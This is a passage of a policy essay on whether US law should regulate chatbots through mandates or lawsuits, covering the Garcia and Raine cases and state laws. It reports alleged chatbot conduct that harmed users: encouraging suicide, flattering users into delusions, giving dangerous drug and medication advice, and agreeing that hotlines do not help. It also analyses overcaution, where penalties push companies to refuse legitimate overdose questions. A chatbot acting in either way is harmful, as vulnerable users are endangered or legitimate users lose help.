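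Most chatbot conversations are also private. Researchers could collect public posts from social networks, but they cannot see what a chatbot tells a teenager unless the family or the company shares it. However, legislators have moved much faster on chatbots than they did on social networks. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, New York passed the first law specifically on chatbots in 2025, and other states soon followed. Because so many legislatures have already acted, the warning against repeating a long delay is weaker.

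### What advocates ask for

JCOTS organises its recommendations around six principles: legislators should reduce extreme harm for all users, regulate design features instead of content, require transparency, give users a choice of settings, review how a law works after passing it, and consult the people it affects, including young people.

Other groups' proposals overlap with this list and are often stricter. The most common demands are:

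- Crisis protocols, because a failure here can cost a life. JCOTS wants them for adults as well as minors. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, which sets out Data & Society's recommendations, would have chatbots also recognise growing despair and signs of psychosis, make the conversation less intense, and direct the user to human help.
- Limits on manipulative design, because telling people that they are talking to a machine may not be enough. Most of the users in Data & Society's research already knew this and still found comfort in the conversations. Oduro would ban chatbots from suggesting that they are physically near or encouraging users to cut themselves off from other people.
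- Independent audits, because a company has an interest in passing its own tests. California's SB 1119, as it stood in July 2026, would require one every year for companion chatbots. Prinstein wants independent testing before a product reaches children at all.
- Incident reports, because regulators otherwise learn about deaths from the news. Virginia's SB 796, one of two bills that legislators sent to JCOTS for study, would give operators 15 days to report any death, suicide attempt or severe injury that they know has a link to their chatbot.
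- Access for researchers, so that people without a financial interest can check the companies' claims.

Advocates disagree about how much a company should have to prove. The advocacy groups Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight at first supported SB 243, the companion chatbot law that California passed in 2025. CalMatters (2025) reported that they dropped their support after amendments that they thought conceded too much to the industry. They instead backed AB 1064, which would have let a company offer a chatbot to children only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of harming them, for example by encouraging self-harm. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media (2025), called the bill's safeguards "reasonable and responsible". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Common Sense Media blamed lobbying by technology companies in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*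 (2025).

AB 1064 set a very demanding standard. A model's replies are partly random, so nobody can show that a harmful reply is impossible. The number of chatbots that could have met the standard would have depended on how courts interpreted the word "foreseeably". A strict interpretation might have kept children from using nearly all chatbots, which some supporters would have welcomed.

Common Sense Media worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots in California. Other child safety groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the legislature, and the two partners halted the measure. SB 1119 builds on their proposal. It would limit a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and only a parent could change these limits. The episode shows that at least one large developer will accept some legal requirements if it can help write them.

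EPIC prefers a law that covers all chatbots and users of any age. It wrote such a bill as a model for state legislators, with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) write in *People-First Chatbot Bill* that "chatbots are products, not people", and compare them to phone chargers that catch fire and airbags that fail to open. Under the bill, companies would have to assess the risks to users every month, reduce them as state rules require, and publish safety information. They could not use conversations to target advertisements. A user could sue for at least $5,000 for each breach of the privacy rules. Data & Society, a nurses' union and parents' groups such as ParentsSOS have endorsed the bill.

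The model bill would also make a company strictly liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, meaning the company would be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. Because this liability applies only after someone has been hurt, it belongs as much to the case for lawsuits as to the case for mandates. The bill contains no specific crisis protocol. Its drafters apparently expect the threat of liability, and rules that the state's attorney general would write later, to make companies adopt one. Companies would be free to find better methods, but they would have to guess what will satisfy a court.

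### Regulating design instead of content

The law could regulate what a chatbot may say, for example by forbidding replies that encourage self-harm (a content rule), or how it works, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations, how easily a user can leave, and which personality it has by default (a design rule). JCOTS prefers design rules. It suggests measures such as a break reminder every two hours, an easy exit, and a default version that flatters less and does not engage in romantic talk. Adults who wanted the romantic version could create an account and switch it on.

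This approach is practical because legislators cannot list every dangerous sentence in advance, and the same sentence can help one person and endanger another, as the itinerary for the sleepless driver would. Design rules may also be easier to defend in American courts, where the First Amendment protects the rights to speak and to listen, although judges have not yet decided how far it covers chatbots. JCOTS would base exemptions on design too. A law could exempt any chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations or that nobody can use for more than three hours at a stretch, rather than exempting customer service chatbots as a category.

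The distinction between design and content is less clear for chatbots than for other products, because a chatbot's design affects the user mainly through its words. An inspector can test an exit button without reading any conversations, but has to read the replies to judge whether a company has limited flattery. SB 1119 would prohibit "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, which it defines by their likely effect on the child's autonomy and choices. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a particular reply qualifies. The JCOTS proposals also cover some content. Their crisis protocols depend on what the user says, and they would ban chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals.

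JCOTS was studying emotional harm. Its design rules suit that purpose but would do little about false statements or sexualised images of strangers. A less flattering model might help the sleepless driver question his belief that he no longer needs sleep. A reminder after two hours would come too late because he needs only one reply from the chatbot.

### Transparency as a way to gather evidence

Legislators need to agree on much less to require transparency. One who doubts that chatbots injure many people can still vote to make companies report incidents, because the reports might confirm those doubts. For families, transparency is also a matter of justice. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) wrote that no company should be able to hide evidence of harm to children behind fine print, and that "transparency and accountability must be the rule".

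JCOTS wants companies to send Virginia's health agencies their risk assessments, yearly summaries of users' complaints, and data on how often they refer people to crisis services and how often the model responds badly to a crisis. Local mental health services would separately record crises linked to digital products. After a year, JCOTS would judge the quality of the information and recommend changes. This would let legislators correct a law they had passed on incomplete evidence.

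Raw counts of suicidal conversations could easily be misleading. A company that searches for them carefully will report more than one that barely looks, so it could appear more dangerous. Oduro asks for figures that would help with this problem, including how often a company's system misses a crisis, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long it takes to put the user in touch with a person. Even these figures depend on the company checking a sample of the conversations its system did not flag.

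Under SB 1119, audit reports would go to California's attorney general and stay confidential, though approved researchers could study anonymised and combined data. This would protect trade secrets and users' privacy, but a parent choosing between two chatbots would not see the audit of either. The monthly publication in EPIC's model bill would help parents more, provided that the state chose measures that companies could not easily manipulate.

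Incident reports cannot establish that a chatbot caused an injury, because people already in crisis may turn to chatbots for help. Prinstein (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, therefore asks for data on people's chatbot use to be linked to surveys or health records, with their full consent and privacy protections. Researchers could then see whether a person's health worsened before or after heavy use began. Only the companies have the usage data, and few are likely to share it unless a law requires them to.

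## The case for relying on lawsuits

The law could make chatbot companies pay when their products injure people and let them decide which safeguards would prevent those injuries. A company knows its own model better than legislators do, and it can change a safeguard in a day, whereas amending a statute usually takes months. A jury can also read one person's conversations in full, so it could deal with a case like the sleepless driver's, which someone writing a rule in advance would probably not have foreseen.

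Many of the people suing also want new laws. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia took their complaints to the Senate as well as to court. The disagreement is therefore about whether lawsuits alone are enough.

### What an injured person has to prove

Most chatbot lawsuits rely on legal claims that are much older than chatbots. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and injuring someone as a result. In a defective design claim, the plaintiff (the person suing) argues that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous, often by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. Where strict liability applies to such a claim, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users about it. A wrongful death claim lets close relatives sue for their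 losses when negligence or another wrong kills someone.

Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. The test requires a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and seriously injures ten of them each year. For $8 million a year, the company could hire staff to review alarming conversations, which would prevent five of the injuries. If a court values each injury at $5 million, the reviewers would prevent $25 million in harm, so a company that doesn't hire them is negligent. The company could prevent one more injury by ending every conversation in which a user mentions feeling sad. That would cost little to program, but many people would lose a conversation that helped them. If that loss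 comes to $40 million, the company has no duty to end those conversations, because the benefit is only $5 million.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. If the reviewers prevented one injury a year instead of five, the benefit would fall to $5 million and the company would be right not to hire them. The best evidence is probably in the company's own records. Plaintiffs can get these through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents.

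The same numbers show why liability might make detailed rules unnecessary. A company that expects to pay $25 million for avoidable injuries will spend $8 million to prevent them even if no rule requires it. But this works only if injured people sue and win. If only one in five does, the company expects to pay $5 million and saves money by doing nothing. Punitive damages, which a jury can add to punish especially bad conduct, may make up some of the difference.

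### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she alleged that his long, intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI had led to his death. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and breaches of Florida's consumer protection law, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

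Character.AI replied that its chatbot was a service, to which product liability does not apply, and that users had a First Amendment right to receive what it wrote. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. As National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains, she treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's complaint was about specific design features, and she was not prepared to hold that its output was protected speech. In July she refused to let the company appeal immediately.

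At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling means only that Garcia had a valid claim if she could prove them. The parties settled before a jury could decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges can follow it if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

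Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used, and drew him deeper into hopelessness when a trusted person might have urged him to get help (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

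The parents also allege that OpenAI documented the themes of Adam's conversations in detail but never stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material, so it could have blocked these conversations too. If that is right, a safer design was available. But recognising a request for a song's lyrics is probably easier than judging a teenager's state of mind, so the comparison doesn't show how well such a block would have worked.

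OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said Adam had told the chatbot about having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. A jury that read the whole chat history would be better able to judge which replies mattered than anyone who has seen only the excerpts each side chose.

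In February 2026 the court coordinated Raine with eleven other cases against OpenAI so that one judge can handle the questions they share. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists a suit by Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT repeatedly told he had made a mathematical discovery. In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

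### The lawsuits of 2026

Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in June 2026 over the suicide of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports her allegation that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, but OpenAI's systems never sent the conversations to a human reviewer. Carrier also alleges that ChatGPT at first recommended a crisis hotline, but agreed with Alice when she later said that hotlines did not help. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available.

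Carrier wants damages and a court order that would make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically and display warnings. Such an order would limit the company's choice of safeguards as much as a statute would. The judge would also have to decide on the evidence of one case or a small group of cases, but the order would affect other users, and ending the conversation could leave one of them alone at a very bad moment. If courts are to leave the choice of safeguards to companies, they should award damages and be wary of orders like this one.

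In October the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases against OpenAI, which it expects to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. A classifier that looks for talk of self-harm might well miss a discussion of Greek ethics. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information.

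Other families blame ChatGPT's medical advice. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, allege that ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach" and failed to warn him about lethal combinations, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

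Also in June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of giving information to school shooters, offering guidance on self-harm and addicting young users. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits were filed separately but share the same lawyers and much of the same text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app and a promise, which they say it broke, to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Several also object to its collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about its testing of autonomous agents.

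A state that sues over misleading claims generally has to show that the company deceived consumers, which is easier than showing, as the families must, that a chatbot caused a particular death. But if the state wins, the company may only have to change its advertising and pay a penalty. It could then keep selling the same chatbot unless the court ordered more.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

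Strict liability traditionally covers physical goods, not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT "a software-based service" in court filings. Judges have disagreed about whether social media counts as a product, according to National Law Review. In 2023 a California state court dismissed a design claim because it considered Facebook closer to a service. A federal court in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed feature was a product. The Garcia court also looked at design features, so its ruling is closer to the California federal court's approach.

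If courts decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, plaintiffs will have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they can still win. In the coordinated social media cases in California, the judge threw out the product liability claims but let the negligence claim proceed, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports.

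Another difficulty is that a plaintiff may be unable to say how the company should have built the model. Engineers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code and propose a corrected version, but no such line produces a chatbot's reply. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model produces certain words rather than others. A plaintiff can more easily criticise the safeguards around the model, for instance by asking why no classifier ended a conversation or why nobody reviewed it. Engineers can test such safeguards, and many companies already use them.

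A company might also use this unpredictability as a defence by arguing that the AI acted on its own. In October 2025, California barred that defence for anyone who develops, alters or uses AI by passing AB 316 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*, 2025). The law leaves other defences available. OpenAI can still argue that it took reasonable care or that ChatGPT did not cause the injury, and it has mostly relied on those arguments so far.

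### Section 230 and text the model wrote

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for publishing what other people wrote. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can generally sue the user but not the network. The protection does not cover content that a company helped to create.

Critics say a chatbot's developer is the author of a harmful reply because the company trained the model that produced it. Developers could answer that a model works more like a search engine or summarising tool, because it draws on text other people wrote. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* sets out both positions.

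The developers' answer is plausible when a chatbot repeats a passage from a website. It is much weaker for a reply like the one about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because ChatGPT invented the murders and there was no original author to blame. Character.AI's characters fall in between, because a user may have written the description that makes a character cruel, but the company's model writes the insults.

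Courts have not settled whether Section 230 immunity covers chatbots. Social media companies have often used it to defeat lawsuits over other people's posts, so plaintiffs now focus on how companies designed the platforms. This argument overcame the immunity in the California litigation that led to the March verdict. Chatbot plaintiffs can make the same argument about features such as flattery and memory, and can add that no other person wrote the words.

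### Proving that the chatbot caused the injury

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct probably contributed to the injury, not that it was the only cause. In California, for example, the conduct must have been a substantial factor. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't defeat his parents' claim, because a company can be liable for making an existing danger worse. But they do make it harder to show that he would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently, and research on chatbot users in general can't settle that question.

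Habib's family can answer this defence more easily. They say he had no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. But families do not always know about a teenager's troubles, and ruling out the causes investigators looked for does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

When a user kills someone else, the victims' families also have to show that the company could have foreseen it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI will have a harder time arguing this about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families in seven lawsuits allege that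 the company had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but never told the authorities, Michigan Public reported.

If the Tumbler Ridge families win because OpenAI had flagged the account, other companies may conclude it is safer to monitor less. Courts can prevent this by also holding a company responsible for dangers it should have noticed.

Whether a person can sue can also depend on the kind of injury. A federal court in New York dismissed claims about addictive design because that state's law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defendants' side. Someone in New York who spent months in psychosis but was not physically hurt might therefore have no product liability claim.

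### Late, secret and missing lawsuits

Courts usually act after the injury, and slowly. More than fifteen months after the Raines sued, no jury had heard their case. By the time there is a verdict, the model at issue may no longer be available, although the verdict would still serve as a warning to companies about the next one. Companies sometimes respond before a verdict. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, its account of how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, on the day the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors thirteen months after Garcia sued. Legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so these changes cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

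Having many courts involved slows things further. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts that will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI. Some private lawsuits are in federal court, including one over a man who killed himself and another person after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause that case because of overlapping state cases, but he refused and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reported. Courts may rule differently, and companies will not know what the law requires until higher courts settle the matter.

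A settlement brings a family money sooner and spares them a trial, but it also ends discovery. Garcia's case had survived the motion to dismiss, and discovery could have shown what Character.AI and Google knew. A family has every right to accept an offer, even though the public may learn less.

Some defendants cannot pay damages. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company, and the plaintiffs have to wait with its other creditors. The threat of damages does little to restrain a start-up that expects to run out of money before a verdict. Requiring companies to carry insurance would help, but that requirement would itself be a legal mandate.

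Small injuries to many people rarely reach court. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake has lost something important, but such cases pay too little for a lawyer to live on. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of many, which makes small claims worth bringing. A mother and her two children proposed one against OpenAI in October over its collection of children's data. But class actions work best when everyone suffered the same harm, and chatbot conversations differ between users. State attorneys general can also sue for the public, as nine have now done against OpenAI.

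Supporters of lawsuits reply that discovery has exposed facts no regulator had obtained, but the chatbot cases offer little support for this so far. A lawsuit made the Kentucky transcripts public, but the state included redacted versions in its first complaint, so it must have had them before discovery in its own case began. The Tumbler Ridge families already knew about the flagged account when they sued. Reuters obtained Meta's rules on romantic chats with children without a court's help. Discovery may still reveal a lot in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs' lead lawyers have been in place only since August.

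## The case against mandates

People oppose mandates for two main reasons. Some think legal duties would keep people from reading, writing and asking things they have a right to. Others think legislators don't yet know which safeguards work and can't amend a law as fast as a company can change a chatbot. Few opponents deny that chatbots have hurt people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concedes that some AI systems have had troubling conversations with vulnerable users. EFF's *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026) proposes responding with targeted enforcement against bad actors and privacy laws that protect everyone.

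### Difficult questions and cautious companies

Adults can have good reasons to ask about subjects that would worry a safety reviewer. A nurse may want to know which doses of a drug are dangerous, a novelist may be writing about a suicidal character, and someone with a terminal illness may want to talk about dying without getting a helpline number every time. A chatbot company usually can't tell these users from people in danger.

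Penalties encourage a company to refuse all questions about overdoses. Suppose each answer earns the company one cent, and one answer in a million leads to a $500,000 penalty. The expected penalty is 50 cents per answer, so the company loses an average of 49 cents each time it answers. It will stop answering, even if almost everyone who asks is a nurse, a student or a worried parent. These numbers are invented, but most proposed laws would punish harmful answers and ignore harmful refusals. Damages from lawsuits have the same effect, so people who make this argument cannot simply recommend lawsuits instead.

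The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, objects to a New York bill, S 5668, that would fine a provider when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply leads to demonstrable harm. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* points out that the bill would cover true statements as well as false ones. The bill would also shut down some companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user mentions possible self-harm. That might end a dangerous conversation, but it might also cut off someone who was finding it helpful.

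After the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media in August 2025, Bluesky and Nextdoor announced that they would block all internet addresses in the state rather than comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). EFF expects similar decisions about chatbots. Its *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026) gives the example of a teenager who contacts a shop's customer service chatbot about a problem with an order. The shop can either build a full age-verification system or keep teenagers out, and EFF thinks many shops would keep them out.

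The largest chatbot companies can afford to comply, and they want young users. OpenAI built a separate mode for teenagers instead of excluding them. Now that sixteen states have chatbot laws, researchers could ask chatbots the same sensitive questions before and after a law takes effect. If the answers stayed as complete, the argument about overblocking would be much weaker.

### Age checks and anonymity

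Much of the criticism targets a federal bill called the GUARD Act. The bill would require every user of a covered chatbot to create an account and verify their age, and it would bar minors from AI companions, according to *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, a paper from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. EFF's *Tell Congress Oppose the GUARD Act* warns that a typed birth date would not be enough, so companies would have to collect identity documents or biometric data such as a face scan, and adults who could not prove their age would lose access. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, quoted by Brown, argues that this burdens the rights of "every adult, not just minors".

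Congress narrowed the bill in spring 2026, but EFF still expects smaller developers to block younger users or remove conversational features, because the penalties are severe and the standards are vague.

Anonymity matters more for chatbots than for most websites because people tell chatbots so much. A woman might ask how to leave a violent husband, or a man might ask whether his drinking could cost him his job. If the company also has their identity documents, a data leak or a court order could connect their names to these conversations.

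A company can estimate users' ages, as OpenAI does, instead of asking everyone for a document. This also intrudes on privacy, because the software has to analyse everyone's behaviour. An outside service could instead confirm that a user is over 18 without telling the chatbot company who they are. If independent tests found that such a system was accurate and that nobody could link the check to the user's conversations, most of the anonymity argument against age checks would fail.

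Another federal proposal, the CHATBOT Act, concerns parents' control over teenagers. It would require chatbot services to use family accounts for users under 18, with settings locked at their most restrictive, according to Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*. For nearly three decades, federal law has required parents' consent before websites collect personal information from children under 13. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) calls the bill a dramatic expansion of that law. Parents of a ten-year-old may well want these controls, but a 17-year-old who is afraid of her parents could lose a private place to ask for advice.

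Many mandates don't require age checks. A company can report deaths to a regulator, pay for an audit or run a crisis protocol without knowing how old anyone is. The privacy objection is therefore a strong reason to reject some bills, but it hardly applies to the rest.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The First Amendment restricts the American government, including its courts, but not private companies, so OpenAI may train ChatGPT to avoid any subject. If a state orders OpenAI to make ChatGPT avoid a subject, or a court awards damages for what ChatGPT wrote, the company can argue that the government is suppressing speech. Judges then have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech and, if so, whose rights are at stake.

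Judge Anne Conway considered a First Amendment defense of chatbot output in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Character.AI compared its chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which receive First Amendment protection. Conway replied that the company had not explained how its chatbots were like either one. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot.

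Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about social media. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, Barrett reasoned, the algorithm carries out a choice people made. But if the company lets an AI model decide what counts as hateful, perhaps no person has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second situation. She was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage", which left the question open for later in the case.

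FIRE, which supported Character.AI's request for an immediate appeal, thinks she overlooked the people involved. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that developers express themselves through the decisions they make in training a model, and users through what they write to it. Nobody in the case claimed that the chatbot itself had rights. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also criticises the ruling.

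FIRE's argument is convincing when a reply reflects what the developer wanted. If OpenAI trains ChatGPT to discuss both sides of a political dispute, its answers express an editorial policy much as a newspaper's articles do. The argument is harder to apply to output that the developer was trying to prevent. Google admitted that Gemini's message telling a student to die broke the company's rules, so the message can hardly have been Google's own expression, and the student hadn't asked for it.

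Users may also have a right to receive speech, whoever produced it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for communist propaganda mailed from abroad, to protect the people who wanted to read it. Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller who had been able to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But the users' right would help Character.AI only if the chatbots' output was speech, and she had not accepted that it was.

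FIRE warns that if the First Amendment does not protect AI output, the government will have "almost limitless power" over the information that chatbots may provide. A state could then forbid them to explain evolution or criticise the governor. Judges will probably want to avoid that result, which is a good reason to expect them to give the output some protection. The law could still punish defamation, fraud, true threats and child sexual abuse material, which are exceptions to the First Amendment.

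### How courts test a law

If chatbot output is speech, the state's chances in court depend on the kind of rule it has made. Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to a rule that restricts speech because of its content. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest, such as preventing suicides, and that no less restrictive rule would serve it.

In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that required people to verify their age before downloading apps. He found that it probably restricted speech because of its content, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025). Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) notes that he acknowledged the danger, mentioning suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, but decided that he was "bound by the rule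 of law".

Courts are more willing to allow age checks for sexual material. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites, and a state could probably defend a similar rule for chatbots that produce explicit content. Courts disagree about services that mostly carry other speech. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a law that restricts minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis attribute that decision to moral panic in *netchoice*, a page of posts on the website Techdirt. In the same month a federal judge in Nebraska blocked rules requiring age checks and parental consent but let the state require a dashboard that shows parents a child's messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

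A design rule that applies regardless of content usually faces an easier test, called intermediate scrutiny. The state needs an important interest, and the rule must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. Whether a rule passes depends largely on how precisely the law describes the design. California limits personalised feeds for minors, and in August 2026 a federal judge refused a request by TikTok, Meta and YouTube to block those limits. Davila (2026) concluded in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* that the companies had not shown that the limits were likely to violate their rights.

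Arkansas was less successful with a law against any design, algorithm or feature that a social media company knows has certain harmful effects. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025 because it prohibited too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). A rule on chatbots' memory or exit buttons would resemble California's law because it names a feature. California's SB 1119 would ban "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. That ban would be more like the Arkansas law, because a company would have to predict how its chatbot's replies will affect someone.

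Companies can also object to required disclosures. Courts generally let a state require sellers to disclose plain, undisputed facts, such as a food's ingredients, but they are stricter if the state makes a company repeat a contested opinion. In November 2025 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about social media's effects on their health (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). Colorado has appealed. NetChoice, the trade association that won the case, has since sued Minnesota and New York over similar warnings. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) sums up the association's position in its title: "The government cannot force websites to speak for the state."

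A reminder that the user is talking to a machine should be easier to defend in court, because no company disputes that it is true. A warning that chatbots damage mental health would face the same problem as Colorado's warning. Even reporting duties are open to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful material, so the risk assessments that advocates want for chatbots would need careful drafting.

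### The Minnesota case

The closest thing to a later ruling on a chatbot law is a lawsuit over a Minnesota law on AI-generated images. The state banned AI "nudification" in May 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for the ban. The law forbids companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. Penalties can reach $500,000. xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech.

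Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 4 September. xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which he took as a sign that it did not fear irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it does not show what the judges thought of the free speech argument.

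Some people who despise these tools still oppose the law. In *strict scrutiny*, another page of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis say that society should shun anyone who uses such apps, but they call Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad". But the threat of a penalty apparently changed Grok within about five weeks. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by the time Frank ruled, although the company says that Grok already had "rigorous protections".

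### Young science and slow statutes

Some opponents argue that legislators know too little about what causes harm and may therefore require the wrong safeguard. Even JCOTS, which recommends mandates, admits that there is little evidence on which design features cause harm across the population.

Lawmakers already disagree about something as simple as how often a chatbot should issue reminders. California's SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours that tells minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. JCOTS suggests a break reminder every two hours, and the GUARD Act would have chatbots disclose that they are machines every 30 minutes. These figures look like guesses. A wrong guess might only annoy people, but a company must follow it until legislators amend the law, even if its engineers have found something better.

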